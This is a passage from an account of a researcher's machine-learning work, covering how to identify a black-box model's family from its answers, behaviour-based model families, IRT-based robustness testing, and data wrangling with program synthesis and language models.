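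CASP-DM had added to the standard process. In "CRISP-DM Twenty Years Later", which dblp lists under 2021, the same eight authors asked whether a fixed process suited data science at all. They concluded that it still largely works for projects with a clear goal, such as predicting which customers will leave. Exploratory projects may begin with a dataset and no particular question, and the team decides what to do next based on what it finds. For these projects, the authors proposed a more flexible model in which each project follows its own path, or trajectory, through the possible activities.

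## Comparing and testing trained models, 2017–2026

In 2017 Ramírez-Quintana, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Fernando Martínez-Plumed published a study of a learning system applied to problems from human intelligence tests. In much of her later work, she also studies what people can conclude about a model from its answers.

### Intelligence tests for a learning system

The gErl system learns rules from examples. Its users supply the operators that turn one rule into another, and gErl learns from rewards which operator to try next. Because users can change the operators, the same system can work on very different problems.

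"A computational analysis of general intelligence tests for evaluating cognitive development" (2017) tested gErl on three kinds of problem: picking the odd one out, continuing series of letters, and completing Raven's matrices, which are grids of shapes with one missing. The team wanted to know which basic ideas, such as sameness, order and counting, each kind of problem requires, and whether such tests could track a machine's development as it acquires new concepts.

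gErl had not been designed for intelligence tests, but the team still advised caution in using human tests to judge machines. To continue the series a, b, c, d, a person has to notice that alphabetical order matters. A user who gives gErl an operator that replaces a letter with the next one has already done much of that work for it. Without the operator, gErl may fail, but only because it doesn't know the alphabet.

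People who do well on letter series tend to do well on other mental tasks, so psychologists can treat the score as a sign of broader ability. This correlation need not hold for machines, which is another reason for caution. A program written only for letter series could get full marks and be unable to do anything else.

### Identifying a model from its answers

A bank might use a model to tell customers whether they qualify for a loan without revealing how the model decides. Researchers call such a model a black box. In *Identifying the Machine Learning Family from Black-Box Models* (2018), Fabra-Boluda, Ferri Ramírez, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and Ramírez-Quintana asked whether an outsider could work out what kind of model a black box was, such as a decision tree or a neural network. Attackers would find this useful because models of the same kind often have similar weaknesses.

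The outsider invents a set of cases, submits them to the black box and records its answers. The outsider then trains several imitators on these answers, one from each family of techniques, and guesses that the black box belongs to the same family as the imitator that agrees with it most. The team had trained its mimetic models in much the same way, but to explain a model rather than identify its family.

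To measure agreement, the team used Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement)
        / (1 - chance agreement)
```

Suppose two models each reject 10% of loan applications. If they chose at random, they would both accept 81% and both reject 1%, agreeing on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

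The team's other approach was to train another classifier, called a meta-model, to predict the family of a new black box. The same five authors returned to the problem in *Cracking black-box models* (Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues, 2025). They say that knowing the family is useful to attackers and also helps people understand how the black box behaves.

The closest imitator may use a different technique from the model it copies, because some techniques can copy almost anything. A random forest, a large ensemble of decision trees, might copy a neural network better than another neural network with different settings would. A meta-model can learn to allow for this.

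### Families based on behaviour

Identifying a family of techniques is only useful if its members behave alike. Textbooks usually group techniques by how they work, but techniques that work similarly don't necessarily give similar answers. In *Family and Prejudice*, Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues (2020) grouped them by their answers.

Models trained on the same data tend to agree where there are plenty of training cases and differ where there are few. If a clinic has no records of 95-year-olds with a high fever, each technique will extrapolate differently. Ordinary test data contain few such cases, so the team generated its own test data. For each numerical attribute, such as age, it drew values from a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the training data. For categorical attributes, it drew each value about as often as it occurred in the training data.

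The computer drew each attribute independently of the others, so some combinations were rare or impossible. These combinations had been a drawback in training mimetic models, but here they helped show how the techniques extrapolate.

The team started with 100 public datasets from OpenML, a website where researchers share data and results. After cleaning, it kept 75, of which 42 had two classes and 33 had more. It trained 65 models on each dataset, using some techniques several times with different settings. It then calculated kappa for each of the 2,080 pairs of models and averaged the results over the datasets.

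The families were formed using 1 − kappa as the distance between two models. Each model started in its own group, and the two closest groups were merged at each step. The distance between two groups was the largest distance between a model in one and a model in the other. A standard test of how compact and well separated the groups were gave the best result with 18 families.

Some of these matched the textbook categories. All the ordinary neural networks, for instance, ended up together. Support vector machines, which separate classes with a straight or curved boundary, split into two groups. Those with straight boundaries joined logistic regression and other linear methods, while those with curved boundaries formed their own family. An attacker or user who knew only that a model was a support vector machine would therefore know little about its behaviour.

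The families also depended on the number of classes in the data. With two classes, some of the curved support vector machines were grouped with the neural networks, but with more classes they were grouped with the nearest-neighbour methods, which label a case by looking at similar known cases. Fabra-Boluda and colleagues suggest this may be because some techniques were designed for two classes and have to be adapted for more. Several of the 18 families are unsurprising because they contain only versions of one technique.

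### Choosing which models to try

The team tested the families on a practical problem. A user with a new dataset can't know which model will work best, and trying all 65 takes time. One strategy is to try them in order of how well they did on other datasets. But if the top five are similar and the first does badly, the next four probably will too.

The alternative strategy was to try the best-ranked model from each family before trying a second model from any of them. On 50 new datasets, the team recorded the best accuracy found after each attempt and compared the areas under the resulting curves. A larger area means the strategy found good models sooner.

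The strategy of trying different families beat reputation alone on 37 datasets, lost on 7 and tied on 6. It beat random order on 43 and lost on 7. It beat the same strategy with 17 textbook families on 28, lost on 11 and tied on 11.

The gains were often small. In the six examples the paper plots, the gain over reputation in average best accuracy ranged from zero to 1.6 percentage points. The reputations were based on only ten datasets, so a ranking based on more evidence might have been harder to beat.

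The choice of model within each family also mattered. When the team used the ranking only to order the families and picked a model from each at random, the new families did no better than the textbook ones, with 22 wins, 24 losses and 4 ties. The results support trying varied models more strongly than they support using these 18 families.

### Difficulty and robustness

A model may do well on clean test data but change its answers when a sensor is slightly inaccurate. *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty* (Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues, 2022) examines how such changes depend on the difficulty of each case. If a model fails on a case that almost every other model gets right, the problem is probably specific to that model.

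The team estimated difficulty with item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. IRT places the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question on the same scale. Here the models were the people and the cases were the questions. In its simplest form, with the steepness of the curve set to 1, the formula is:

```
chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty - ability))
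```

If a model's ability equals a case's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of getting the case right. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. The computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of which models got which cases right.

A simpler measure of difficulty would be the share of models that get a case wrong. The team objects that an odd model, one that fails easy cases and solves hard ones, can distort this share, whereas IRT gives more weight to models that behave as expected. But the team used the one-parameter version of IRT, which gives every case the same steepness. If all the models have answered all the cases, this version ranks cases in the same order as the simple share. In that case, it doesn't protect the ranking from odd models, but it does put difficulty and ability on a common scale.

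The tests used three datasets, on recognising letters and handwritten digits and on steering a robot along a wall. To estimate difficulty, the team took up to 2,000 sets of results per dataset from OpenML. It then trained 18 models of its own, one from the centre of each behavioural family.

The team perturbed numbers by adding random noise with a spread equal to 20% of the attribute's normal spread. For example, if patients' temperatures typically vary by 1°C, the noise would typically be about 0.2°C, and a reading of 38.5°C would usually stay between 38.1°C and 38.9°C. For categories, the method kept the old value with a probability of about 82% and otherwise drew a new one, which could be the same as the old one. The team grouped the test cases by difficulty and perturbed between none and all of the cases in each group.

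It then used kappa to compare each model's answers before and after the noise was added. It didn't check them against the original labels because noise can change the correct answer, as when a slightly altered 3 looks more like an 8. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that is consistently wrong can still score well. A crude model may also keep its answers because it has few boundaries and small changes rarely carry a case across one.

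### Which models held up

Most models changed their answers more on difficult cases, as the team had expected. These cases often lie near the boundary between classes, where a small change is enough to alter the answer. Neural networks, logistic regression, nearest neighbours and support vector machines followed this pattern to varying degrees. For naive Bayes, which treats attributes as independent, the amount of noise mattered more than the difficulty of the case.

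Noise and difficulty had little effect on three models: PART, which learns a list of rules; partial least squares, a linear method; and learning vector quantisation, which compares cases with a small set of typical examples. These were the most robust by the paper's measure, though not necessarily the most accurate.

On the handwritten digits, some decision trees and a rule learner called JRip were less stable on easy cases than on harder ones. JRip labelled 479 cases in the easiest group as 6, but only 256 after the team perturbed them all. This would not have shown in an average over all the cases, and a user might have assumed that the easy cases were safe.

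When the team grouped the models by robustness, it found three clusters that did not match the behavioural families. Random forests and neural networks fell into the same cluster. PART was in a different cluster from the decision tree C5.0, although the two had behaved very similarly in the 2020 study. Two models can therefore give similar answers on the same cases but react differently to noise.

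Fabra-Boluda and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results cover three datasets, one level of noise and one model per family, so they don't establish that a whole family is robust. *Unveiling the robustness of machine learning families* (Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues, 2024), a journal article, develops the method further and classifies techniques by both robustness and difficulty.

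Noise can also vary in strength, and a ranking of models at one level may not hold at another. One model might be almost unaffected by slight noise but perform much worse once the noise passes a certain level, while another gets steadily worse. Padró-Ferragut, Ramírez-Quintana and Martínez-Plumed (2024) proposed two measures in *Noise Tolerance and Robustness Ranking in Machine Learning Models*. One estimates how much noise a model can take before its performance drops significantly, and the other ranks models at a chosen level of noise. A hospital that knows how accurate its instruments are could use the ranking for the matching noise level. If it doesn't know, the tolerance estimate would be more useful.

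Hernández-Orallo co-wrote most of Ramírez-Quintana's earlier work but none of these three robustness papers. VRAIN names her as the scientific officer for this subject on its page *Robustness of AI models*.

### Beyond tables of data

All these tests used data in tables, so the rankings may not apply to systems that work with photographs or text. Random noise in each column reasonably imitates an inaccurate thermometer, but not fog in front of a camera or a reworded question.

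The general procedure is easier to transfer. For a system that detects objects from a car, Fabra-Boluda and colleagues say that the tester would need suitable test images, a way to estimate their difficulty and realistic ways to alter them. Martínez-Plumed, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues (2022), in *When AI Difficulty Is Easy*, had already estimated IRT difficulty in several areas of AI, including automated reasoning. Ramírez-Quintana was not an author of that paper. Other researchers used IRT to study how image recognition models cope with corrupted pictures in *Do Models see Corruption as we see?*

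IRT can also rate whole datasets. Pereira et al. (2025) used it in *Novel Applications of Item Response Theory for Analysing Data Set Complexity* to assemble two collections of 30 datasets for testing classifiers, one chosen for variety and the other for difficulty. In many comparisons, including some of the team's own, the choice of datasets partly determines which technique wins, and these collections would help with that weakness.

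When a model is already in use, its user has to estimate how difficult each new case is before anyone knows the right answer. The 2022 robustness paper suggests averaging the difficulty of the most similar known cases or training another model to predict it. The user could then rely on the model for easy cases and send hard ones to a different model or a person. This would work badly for cases unlike any in the old data, because their estimated difficulty would be unreliable.

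### Cleaning data with programs and language models

People usually have to tidy data before they can use it to train or test a model. One hospital may write a date as "25 March 1974" and another as "25/3/74". Converting these to a common format is part of data wrangling. DMIP lists work from 2016 on automating this, by Ramírez-Quintana, Lidia Contreras-Ochando and others. The user was to convert one or two entries by hand, and the computer would then find a program to convert the rest.

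This brought Ramírez-Quintana back to learning programs from examples, which she had done with inverse narrowing, and to the same problem of having too many possible programs to search. If a program applies three functions in a row, 10 available functions give 1,000 possible programs, while 200 give 8 million. But with too few functions, the computer may be unable to do the conversion.

FLIP had left the choice of functions to the user. In "Automated Data Transformation with Inductive Programming and Dynamic Background Knowledge" (2019), the team automated this choice with a classifier that predicted from the examples what kind of data they contained or which functions would be useful. Given a date, for example, the system could search mainly among functions for days, months and years. A wrong prediction could leave out a function the program needed. Susumu Katayama, a co-author, had developed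 MagicHaskeller, a system that searches for short programs.

"Can language models automate data wrangling?" (2023), by Gonzalo Jaimovitch-López, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and Ramírez-Quintana, describes a different approach. The team gave versions of OpenAI's GPT a few examples, followed by a new entry to convert. The model wrote the answer directly, so nobody had to choose functions for it. It had already learned a lot about dates, names and units from its training text.

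The team found that the language models could handle a wide range of these tasks, but reliability was still a problem. A program treats every row the same way, and the user can read it to check for mistakes, but a language model that converts rows one by one might get 999 dates right and make up the last one. Much stronger models have since replaced the early GPT versions in the study, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Users can also ask a current model to write a conversion program, then check it and run it on all the rows.

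Ramírez-Quintana also co-wrote "Beyond the Imitation Game" (2023) with hundreds of other researchers. The paper presents BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for testing language models, contributed by researchers at many institutions. Its author list in dblp includes Contreras-Ochando and all five researchers who wrote the 2023 data wrangling paper, so the group probably contributed a data wrangling task.
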